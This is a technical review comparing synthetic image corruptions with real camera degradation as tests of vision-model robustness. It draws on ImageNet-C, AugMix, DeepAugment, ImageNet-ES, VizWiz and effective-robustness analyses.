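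The low contrast may also have mattered. It confined the picture to middle greys, and only the two strongest uniform noises reached pure black or white. Salt-and-pepper noise consists entirely of black and white dots, so it differed more from the training images than it would have with ordinary photographs. When Rusak and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise on full-contrast images, accuracy on the similar impulse noise rose from 24% to 57%.

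Starting from a trained network seems to help too. Rusak and colleagues also tried training from scratch and got worse results. They then applied their method to Inception v3, the network that Ford and colleagues had used, which allows a closer comparison. Averaging the published scores on the compressed ImageNet-C files gives these gains in accuracy:

| Corruptions | Gain in Ford and colleagues' training | Gain in Rusak and colleagues' training |
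|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of noise | 3.7 points | 20.8 points |
| Four kinds of blur | 3.8 points | 9.9 points |
| All twelve corruptions other than noise | 4.0 points | 5.4 points |

The two methods therefore differed enormously on noise and considerably on blur, but much less on their average across all corruptions other than noise. The disagreement is partly about what counts as broad transfer. With σ = 0.5, ResNet-50 gained 29 points on Gaussian noise, 8 on defocus blur and 10 on pixelation. It gained nothing on contrast and lost 2 on fog, roughly as expected if noise training mainly protects against changes in fine detail. The gains on blur and pixelation are useful transfer, but they are much smaller than the gain on noise and don't extend to all the other corruptions.

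Rusak and colleagues found that training on the five noise levels used in the ImageNet-C test, instead of on σ = 0.5, raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 58% to 67% but lowered average accuracy on everything except noise from 47.1% to 45.2%.

### Speckle noise, AugMix and DeepAugment on one network

Developers can alter training images in ways other than adding noise. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, reports corruption errors (lower is better) for ResNet-50 after several kinds of training, including training with speckle noise. Speckle noise multiplies each random number by the pixel's brightness before adding it, so bright areas become noisier than dark ones.

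| Training | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Contrast | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 80 | 75 | 78 | 71 | 77 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 51 | 70 | 77 | 70 | 72 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 67 | 64 | 59 | 57 | 60 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49 | 59 | 65 | 61 | 48 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 43 |

Training on speckle noise lowered ResNet-50's actual error rate from 70.9% to 45.2% on Gaussian noise, but only from 61.5% to 57.4% on defocus blur and from 60.6% to 59.7% on contrast. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 68.3. Nearly three quarters of that improvement came from the three noise corruptions, which make up a fifth of the test, so mCE alone does not show how uneven the gains were.

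DeepAugment with AugMix improved the results much more evenly. The error rate was about 41% on all three corruptions and rose only from 23.9% to 24.2% on clean photographs. Both methods create varied distortions instead of copying one fault.

AugMix works as follows:

1. Choose one to three simple operations at random and apply them in turn. The nine available ones include rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels.
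2. Do this three times, starting from the original photograph each time.
3. Average the three results with random weights, then blend the average with the original.
4. During training, penalise the network if it gives different answers for the original and two such mixtures.

AugMix leaves out operations such as changing contrast and brightness because they are also in the test.

DeepAugment gets its distortions from other neural networks:

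1. Take a network trained to turn one image into another. Hendrycks and colleagues used one that enlarges images, called EDSR, and one that compresses and reconstructs them, called CAE.
2. Damage it at random, for instance by reversing the sign of some weights or switching off some internal signals.
3. Run each training photograph through the damaged network and save the distorted result.
4. Train the classifier on the distorted copies along with the originals.

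The two source networks helped with different types of corruption. With EDSR alone, the score on pixelation fell from 77 to 46, which is plausible because both involve enlarging a coarse image. But with CAE alone, the score on JPEG compression went from 77 to 78, so distortions from a compression network did not protect against a different kind of compression. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix also reduced errors on real blurry photographs, though by less than on simulated blur.

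### How much depends on resemblance to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, object that a test can be unfair even when the test corruptions are left out of training. AugMix never applies motion blur, but it overlays shifted copies of a picture. Averaging the chalkboard row with a copy shifted by one pixel turns the one-pixel stroke of brightness 0.9 into a two-pixel stroke of 0.5, as movement over two pixels would. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, training with overlaid shifts, shears or rotations reduced errors on motion blur, but training with overlaid colour changes didn't.

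To measure resemblance, they apply an operation $t$ to a sample of images and record the average change in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. This gives a vector $f(t)$. For a corruption $c$ and a large random sample $A$ of the operations used in training, the minimal sample distance is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\bar f(c)\big\|,$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average vector for the corruption. The formula uses the nearest training operation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

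They then trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6, so networks trained with operations closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. The distance was a poor predictor of error for brightness. It also put one of the new corruptions far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept.

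Mintun and colleagues then created 30 more corruptions for a new test and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. A training method that had produced general robustness should have helped about as much on the new test.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Improvement over ordinary training, old and new |
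|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| Noise in one square patch of each image | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 and 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch noise and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set patch noise lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five models whose robustness didn't come mainly from altered training images did about as well on both sets, so the new set is unlikely to be simply harder. The best method, DeepAugment with AugMix, cut errors by 31 points on noise made from a single wave but by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles".

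These results are strong evidence that a better ImageNet-C score doesn't establish general robustness. They are weaker evidence against training on blur and noise to handle poor photographs, since cameras don't produce sparkles or checkerboards. If the benefit depends on resemblance, training on simulated blur should help with real blur to the extent that a network responds to the two similarly. This fits the results of Müller and colleagues, who found that training on lens aberrations helped less with the related disc and Gaussian blurs than with the aberrations themselves.

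Adding noise inside a network gives similarly narrow protection. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a corruption shifted the signals in one layer of a small network. They then retrained the later layers on clean images while adding random noise that varied most in the same directions. Under fairly strong motion blur, accuracy was 64%, compared with 30% without noise and 29% with equally strong noise that lacked this directional pattern. For most corruptions, noise modelled on a different corruption helped little or not at all. The main experiments used pictures of clothing 28 pixels wide, and Preble and colleagues left out Gaussian blur because it hardly affected the networks.

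### Teaching a vision-language model to describe the damage

Because a vision-language model can describe what is wrong with a picture, developers can also train it to reason about the degradation. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, to name the type and strength of each degradation, explain its effect on the picture, work out what the clean picture would show, and then answer.

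The training set contained 10,000 examples, made by applying random mixtures of 16 simulated faults, including lens blur, motion blur, noise and compression, to images that already had questions. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The model first learned to imitate a quarter of the examples, then trained on the rest with reinforcement learning. It gained 1 point for each fault it named correctly, minus the error in its estimate of the fault's strength (on a scale from 0 to 1), and lost 1 point for a wrong type. A second reward encouraged longer reasoning for worse images. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from how the language model used the encoder's output.

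On R-Bench, a benchmark of questions and captions for corrupted images, the overall score rose from 0.485 to 0.502. Gemma3-4B scored 0.465 and InternVL-4B 0.471. Three models with adversarially trained encoders scored between 0.183 and 0.372. They also differ from Qwen in other ways, so their low scores don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The more informative comparison is with the same Qwen model trained on the degraded images without the written reasoning, which scored 0.447, lower than the untouched model. On multiple-choice questions about the most degraded images, it scored 0.476, compared with 0.573 for the untouched model and 0.610 for the full method. Simply adding degraded images to training had helped the classifiers, but it made this model worse. Its captions also got worse on mildly degraded images, so part of the loss may come from a change in how it wrote captions.

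Tang and colleagues also added their simulated faults to three ordinary benchmarks, and state that their model's accuracy dropped markedly less than that of the baselines. Their figures don't support this:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, clean to most degraded | Robust-R1, clean to most degraded |
|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6% to 74.5%, a drop of 6.1 points | 81.4% to 75.4%, a drop of 6.1 points |
| MMStar | 54.7% to 48.7%, a drop of 6.1 points | 56.9% to 49.5%, a drop of 7.3 points |
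| RealWorldQA | 65.2% to 60.7%, a drop of 4.6 points | 67.7% to 63.3%, a drop of 4.5 points |

Robust-R1 was more accurate on the degraded images, but its advantage was about as large or larger on the clean ones. These results don't show how it handles naturally poor photographs. The three benchmarks used the same simulated faults as the training, and R-Bench, which the paper treats as its real-world test, also applies corruptions to reference images.

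### Restoring the image first

A developer can also try to repair degraded images before the model receives them, instead of training the model to handle them. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this under ideal conditions by giving a deblurring program the exact kernel that had blurred the photographs, a disc of radius 8. Deblurring raised the original VGG-16's top-5 accuracy on these images from 61.6% to 87.0%. The network trained on a mixture of sharp and defocused images reached 87.2% without deblurring.

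Repairing the images therefore worked about as well as training on blurred ones, so the blur had left most of the information needed to recognise the objects. But the repair took about four minutes per image on a graphics processor of the time. With a real photograph, the program would also have to estimate the blur kernel first, which is difficult and is not necessary when a model is trained on a mixture of blurs.

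Newer multimodal models can repair degraded images themselves. *Robust-U1* (2026) describes a model that generates a clean version of a corrupted picture before answering questions about it. The model outperformed Robust-R1 and BAGEL, a general model that can interpret and generate images, on R-Bench, and its lead grew as the corruption became more severe. This fits the idea that repair helps most when the damage is worst, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the repair from other differences between the models.

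A generated repair can also add mistakes. In one example, models were asked which way a vehicle was facing. Qwen2.5-VL and Robust-R1 answered wrongly from the corrupted picture, while *Robust-U1* restored the vehicle correctly. BAGEL also generated a restoration, but it was incorrect. A generative model fills in what the pixels no longer determine, whereas a deblurring program that is given the kernel works backwards from the pixels. A clear picture of a vehicle facing the wrong way may be more misleading than a blurred one.

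## Tests on photographs that were degraded when taken

Photographs that were degraded when taken contain real blur and noise, so tests that use them don't depend on how well a formula imitates a camera. The degradation is harder to measure, though, because a blurry photograph usually has no sharp original to compare it with. Researchers have collected blurry photographs from the web, photographed the same pictures repeatedly with different camera settings, and studied photographs taken by blind people, who can't look at a picture before sending it.

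### Blurry photographs from Flickr

The most direct check on synthetic blur is Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories that Hendrycks and colleagues published in the same paper as DeepAugment. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for category names together with the word "blurry". They then compared each model's errors on these photographs with its average error on ImageNet-C's four main blurs, which don't include Gaussian blur.

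| Model | Error on sharp ImageNet photographs | Error on the four simulated blurs | Error on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| With an attention module | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
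| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

All rows except the last are versions of ResNet-50. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many labelled pictures as ordinary ImageNet. The attention module helps the network relate distant parts of an image. Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks.

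The ResNet-152 row has an error in the original. Hendrycks and colleagues list this network's errors on the four blurs as 67, 81, 66 and 74, which average 72, but they give the average as 58. The same four numbers appear in another of their tables as corruption errors, which are relative to AlexNet's. Converting them back to ordinary error rates gives an average of about 58, so the printed average is probably right and the four figures are in the wrong units. Basart, one of the paper's authors, repeats the row unchanged in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021).

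Across the nine versions of ResNet-50, errors on simulated and real blur have a correlation of 0.88. The adversarially trained model is an outlier, and without it the correlation is 0.96. Of the 36 pairs of models, 33 are in the same order on simulated blur as on real blur. One pair is tied on simulated blur. The other two are in the opposite order, but the models in each pair differ by only 0.2 percentage points on the real photographs, or two photographs out of 1,000.

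A model's error on simulated blur predicts its error on real blur better than its error on sharp photographs or Gaussian noise does. With the adversarially trained model again left out, the correlation with error on real blur is only 0.18 for error on sharp photographs and 0.72 for error on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. But eight versions of one network are a small sample, and the correlation between error on simulated and real blur could be weaker among models with more varied designs.

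The improvements were smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on simulated blur by 20 points but on real blur by only 7. Among the same eight models, each 10-point reduction on simulated blur went with a reduction of about 3 points on real blur. Adversarial training was an exception, raising error by 9 points on simulated blur and by 13 on real blur. A developer could therefore have used the simulated blurs to choose among these models, but not to estimate how many mistakes the chosen model would make on real photographs.

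Some of this shrinkage may come from the photographs. Nobody matched the strength of the real blur to that of the simulated blur, and a search for "blurry" can also return pictures where only the background is out of focus or the object is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no label check for the blurry photographs, although paid workers and then graduate students checked the labels in their collection of drawings, toys and other renditions. A mislabelled photograph counts as an error for almost every model, which makes the models look more alike.

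Bad labels can't be the whole explanation. The best model was right on 48.3% of the photographs, so at most 51.7% were impossible to get right. Even if that many were, a 20-point gain on the rest would have lowered the overall error by almost 10 points, but it fell by 7.

The search also favours certain kinds of blur. People mostly upload photographs they still think are worth showing, and some people blur a picture on purpose. A blurred photograph of a menu that someone deletes and retakes is less likely to end up on Flickr.

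Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, responding to Taori and colleagues' doubt that gains on such benchmarks carry over to natural images. The table supports this claim for ranking models on blur. It includes no photographs chosen for sensor noise or low resolution, so it is not evidence that pixel noise and rescaling work as stand-ins.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the camera. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise types of shop in Google Street View images from North America. Its error was 27.2% on images from the newer camera system and 28.6% on those from the older one, compared with 56.7% on shops in France. Changing the camera did little harm here, so the camera's settings and the shooting conditions may matter more than the model of camera.

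### The same pictures through a real camera

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, varied the camera settings and the lighting while keeping the picture the same. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen in a completely dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on and off. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. All were taken through a real lens and sensor, and each has a known original, unlike those in the Flickr collection.

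For the 1,000 test pictures they used five automatic exposures and 27 manual settings under each lighting condition. The manual settings combine three values each of:

- **ISO**, the sensor's sensitivity, at 250, 2,000 and 16,000. A higher value brightens the picture but can make it noisier.
- **Shutter speed**, at 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second.
- **Aperture**, the width of the lens opening, at f/5, f/9 and f/16, where a higher number means a narrower opening.

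The slowest shutter setting lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest opening about 10 times as much as the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Combined, these differences amount to a factor of roughly 160,000, so some photographs come out almost black and others almost white. Baek and colleagues note that some photographs have lost the features needed to recognise the object. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 86.3% of the originals. With the lamps on, it was right on 79.0% of photographs at the best manual setting and 4.5% at the worst.

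Unlike an ordinary object, a picture on a screen also gives off its own light. In a follow-up paper, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 of the pictures as objects that only reflect light, under six lighting arrangements. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs and is much harder than the earlier one. The table gives accuracy for five of the twelve models they tested on both datasets. SwinV2-B is a vision transformer, and OpenCLIP-h is a large, openly available CLIP-type model.

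| Model | Original pictures | ES, automatic exposure | ES, average of manual settings | Diverse, automatic exposure | Diverse, average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
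| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

On the screen pictures, ResNet-50 was less accurate with the camera's automatic exposure than it was on average across the manual settings, even though many of those settings were extreme. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures people like. Some of the settings that gave the best accuracy produced photographs so pale that people had trouble making out the object. The effect disappeared for all twelve models on the reflecting pictures, so a bright screen in a dark room may also be unusually difficult for automatic exposure.

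The evidence on synthetic training is mixed. In one experiment, Baek, Park and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the originals of their validation pictures, altered in different ways. In some versions, they replaced half of the training images with photographs taken in their studio.

| Alterations in training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
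| The same plus simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same plus DeepAugment and AugMix | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these, with real captures | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised scores by almost 6 points on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C but lowered them by about 1 point on the real captures of ImageNet-ES. Training on real captures raised scores by 6 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than 1 point on ImageNet-C. Judging by this experiment, a better ImageNet-C score is not a reason to expect better results on photographs from a real camera.

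Results from the released ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix contradict this. That model was 21 points more accurate than the ordinary version on automatic exposures of the screen, and on the reflecting pictures it even beat SwinV2-B, which is more than three times its size. The fine-tuning experiment used only 1,000 originals, which may be too few for such varied alterations to help. But Baek and colleagues list the released model as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the alterations may not account for all of its advantage. The real captures also had an advantage, because they came from the same camera, room and screen as the test, though with different settings.

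Adjusting a model as it processes new images did not reliably help either. Baek and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a network's internal averages using unlabelled photographs. On automatic exposures of the screen, all three lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, from 39.2% to between 30.7% and 34.2%. On the reflecting pictures, they raised it from 13.1% to between 15.8% and 20.0%, but lowered the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, another small network. Choosing a better photograph helped far more. When the camera took all 27 manual shots and ResNet-50 used the one it classified with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose from 32.1% to 78.6% on the screen pictures and from 17.6% to 43.3% on the reflecting ones.

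Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested whether digital edits could replace different exposures. They took seven methods that help CLIP by combining its answers on altered copies of a photograph or by adjusting its prompts, then added copies with changed hue, saturation and brightness. This lowered the accuracy of all seven by between 0.3 and 8 points on ImageNet-ES and made almost no difference on the reflecting pictures. Their own method, which votes over several real exposures of the scene, reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 49.0% for CLIP alone on automatic exposures. The edits probably didn't help because of the saturation described earlier, since darkening a file only gives an even grey once the sensor has recorded white everywhere.

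These captures are a limited check on blur, noise and rescaling. The pictures are flat and don't move, so a slow shutter causes little motion blur, and the foreground can't be sharp while the background is soft. High ISO settings add real sensor noise, but the averages combine them with exposures that are far too dark or too bright. Most of the lost accuracy may therefore come from bad exposure, which none of the three operations imitates.

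### How common each flaw is in photographs by blind people

VizWiz is a phone app through which blind people sent photographs to remote helpers, usually with a question. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020), five paid workers examined each of 39,181 of these photographs. Each worker wrote a caption or marked the photograph as unrecognisable, and ticked any flaws they saw. A flaw counted if at least two workers ticked it. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) introduced VizWiz-Classification, a classification test built from the same source.

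| Flaw | All VizWiz photographs | VizWiz-Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | 52.5% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 35.4% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Finger or other obstruction | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Blur is very common in these photographs, which supports using it in tests. Bad framing is even more common, and blur, noise and rescaling don't reproduce it, because none of them cuts half of a label out of the picture. The list of flaws didn't include noise or low resolution. Workers could have described them under "other", but that category applied to only 0.8% of the photographs. Noise would be most likely in the 5.6% that were too dark.

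Chiu and colleagues also report that 51.6% of the photographs had some flaw, which is less than the share they report for bad framing. The two-vote rule probably explains this. If three workers ticked bad framing and the other two ticked "no flaws", the photograph counted as both badly framed and free of flaws.

Blur and bad framing were more common than obstructions and bad exposure, but they made photographs unrecognisable less often. Workers found 14.8% of all photographs unrecognisable, and 71.0% of those were blurry. Since 41.0% of all photographs were blurry, about 0.710 × 14.8 / 41.0 = 26% of blurry photographs were unrecognisable. The same calculation gives 19% for badly framed photographs and just over 40% for photographs that were obstructed, too dark or too bright. People can usually recognise photographs that only need turning, and 8.3% of photographs with that flaw were unrecognisable.

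These frequencies come only from photographs taken by blind people. Sighted people can see that a picture is blurred and retake it, so their photographs should have fewer flaws. The frequencies for blind users may also have changed as phones have improved.

Chiu and colleagues tried five older automatic measures of image quality on this collection, including neural networks trained on artificially distorted pictures, and none could separate recognisable photographs from unrecognisable ones. They suggest that Gaussian blur, added noise and compression look different from natural faults. They also mention that a poor photograph can still show clearly what the object is, in which case even a perfectly accurate quality score would be a poor guide to recognition.

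### What the flaws cost classifiers

VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers on it, 60 of which used special training or other methods meant to increase robustness. An answer counted as correct if it named any labelled object in the picture. They found that the classifiers performed poorly on photographs with quality problems.

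Every flaw in the table is rarer in the classification test than in the full collection, because an object qualified for the test only if at least two people had named it in their captions. This rule excluded most pictures that nobody could recognise. The categories are also very uneven, with between 4 and 1,311 photographs each, so a few common household objects can dominate the average. If those objects are easy to recognise when blurred, the average will understate the damage to the rest.

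Because the flaws tend to occur together, it is also difficult to attribute a mistake to any one of them. Chiu and colleagues measured this for each pair of flaws $A$ and $B$ as

$$I(A,B)=\frac{P(B\mid A)-P(B\mid \text{not }A)}{P(B)}.$$

The value is zero if $B$ is equally common with and without $A$. It was positive for almost all pairs. Even "too bright" and "too dark" had a value of 0.73, because some photographs had both problems in different places. A simple comparison of blurry and sharp VizWiz photographs would therefore also partly measure the effects of bad framing and light.

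### Vision-language models reading product labels

Many blind people now use vision-language models in place of human helpers. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of these tools, and 77% used them at least weekly to identify products. More than half rarely or never checked the answers with a sighted person. One participant's tool had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was very allergic.

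Garg and colleagues then selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products and had four models describe each one. Researchers checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. A description had to give the product, brand and variety correctly, so calling Coke Zero "Diet Coke" counted as a mistake. A person had identified every product, so the photographs must have held some usable information, though the researchers could also look products up online.

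| Flaws | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
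| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |

Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages may be out of date. The comparison between flaws is more informative. Blur alone lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 20 points and Llama's by 36, compared with good photographs. Bad framing lowered their scores by 15 and 31 points, and it lowered Gemini's and Molmo's slightly more than blur did.

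Of the 1,130 flawed photographs, 143 had only blur and 59% had more than one flaw. A test that applies one corruption at a time therefore leaves out most of them. It may also be impossible to predict the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. If blur and rotation reduced accuracy independently, GPT-4.1 should have been right on about 0.783 × 0.891 / 0.985 = 71% of the photographs with both, but it was right on only 57%. For blur with bad framing, the same calculation gives 66%, slightly below the actual 71%. The gap for blur and rotation could be partly due to chance, since only 75 photographs had both, or the blur in those photographs could have been worse.

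The products differ too. A third of the photographs showed rounded labels, as on cans and bottles, and Garg and colleagues found that these lowered accuracy. If photographs of cans are also blurred more often than those of boxes, a raw comparison would overstate the effect of blur. They adjusted for rounded labels and large blocks of text with a statistical model, but it can only account for recorded features. Adding blur to the good photographs of the same products would have shown how much of the loss blur alone can cause.

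In the table, Molmo was about as accurate as Llama on photographs with blur alone, but it was right half as often as Llama on photographs that only needed turning. People can compensate for a rotated photograph by tilting their heads. A developer who tested the two models only with blur, noise and rescaling would have had no reason to look for Molmo's weakness on rotated photographs.

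## Statistical comparisons across many models

Hendrycks and colleagues compared simulated and real blur mostly on versions of a single network. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. They found that robustness to synthetic corruptions did little to predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. That conclusion depends heavily on how they measured robustness and which photographs they used.

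### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Models that recognise ordinary photographs well tend to recognise unusual ones well too, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is robust or just accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models tested on ordinary and shifted images. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

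To separate the two qualities, they fitted a trend to 78 models that had no special robustness training and no extra data. The trend, β, gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted images from a model with accuracy $x$ on ordinary ones. It is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logarithmic scale that Xu and colleagues used for people:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

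Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond the trend:

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_2-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

Suppose the trend predicts 70% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 82% for one with 90%. If the models actually score 75% and 76%, their ρ values are 75 − 70 = +5 points and 76 − 82 = −6 points. The most accurate model in the study was right on 88.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The trend predicted that its accuracy would fall by 8.6 points on a new set of photographs, but it fell by 7.5, so the model's ρ was +1.1 points.

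A model with a high ρ can still be a poor choice, because a training method may lower accuracy on both kinds of image while placing the model above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images from adding the method to a given model.

### What the corruption scores predicted

Taori and colleagues used natural test images from five collections:

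- **ImageNetV2** is a second ImageNet test set, which other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects in a variety of scenes. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.
- **ImageNet-Vid-Robust** and **YTBB-Robust** contain 1,109 and 2,530 main video frames. Taori and colleagues scored models on these frames alone, and again on the worst result among up to 20 similar frames nearby.
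- **ImageNet-A** contains web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

The researchers calculated each model's ρ on the corruptions and on each natural set, left out the ordinary models, and correlated the corruption values with the natural ones. The correlation between average robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the other.

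The results behind the average differ widely between corruptions and between test sets. Each cell below gives two correlations, the first for corruptions applied in memory and the second for ImageNet-C's compressed files.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, main frames | YTBB-Robust, main frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.27 / 0.41 | −0.07 / 0.40 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.48 | −0.05 / 0.13 |
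| Gaussian noise | −0.01 / 0.08 | −0.13 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.34 | −0.04 / 0.07 |
| Pixelation | 0.27 / 0.31 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.48 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.30 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.16 |

Gaussian blur was one of the better predictors, accounting for up to 45% of the variation on the video frames. Gaussian noise predicted nothing on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The blur result on ObjectNet is hard to trust, since it goes from nothing to 0.40 when compressed files replace the in-memory version. Some models lack results for some tests, so the two ObjectNet figures may not come from the same models.

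Noise was a better predictor of the worst result among neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.71. Adversarially trained models probably account for much of this, because they were on average 6.7 points above the trend on that test. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were less accurate on it than the ordinary network, so a developer who chose a model for its steadiness under noise could have ended up with more mistakes on video.

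The low correlation on ImageNetV2 seems to count less against the corruption scores given how little there was to predict. Ordinary accuracy explained almost all the differences between models there. Across the published list, accuracy on ordinary photographs runs from 32% to 88%, while ρ, which measures what ordinary accuracy leaves unexplained, runs only from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, and some of that variation must be chance.

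### Whether training on blur helped

Training on blur may not help with new photographs, even if robustness to blur correlates with robustness on those photographs. Taori and colleagues state that models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur had no substantial effective robustness on the new collections. Their list of models includes none trained on Gaussian blur, though it has three trained on other blurs. All the networks below are ResNet-50s.

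| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0% | +0.2 |
| Pixelation | 68.5% | +1.2 |
| Motion blur | 67.5% | +1.5 |
| Zoom blur | 61.3% | +1.2 |
| Defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.3 |

The blur-trained networks are slightly above the trend, but so is GoogLeNet (+1.0), an old network with no robustness training. The gain is also useless in practice, because the blur-trained networks lost between 9 and 44 points on ordinary photographs and do only a point or so better than expected on new ones.

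I would not read this as a fair trial of blur training, though.

 

Taori and colleagues corrupted each training image at a random severity, so the networks saw few or no sharp images. Vasiljevic and colleagues had already found that training on blur must also include sharp images.

### Whether the natural tests contain poor photographs

None of the five collections was designed to vary image quality. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet mainly in which photographs were selected. Engstrom and colleagues, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, estimated that correcting for bias in the selection would shrink the usual accuracy loss of 11 to 14 points to 3.6. ObjectNet varies the scene. ImageNet-A consists of images that one network misclassified, and Basart illustrates it with cases where the background led to the wrong label.

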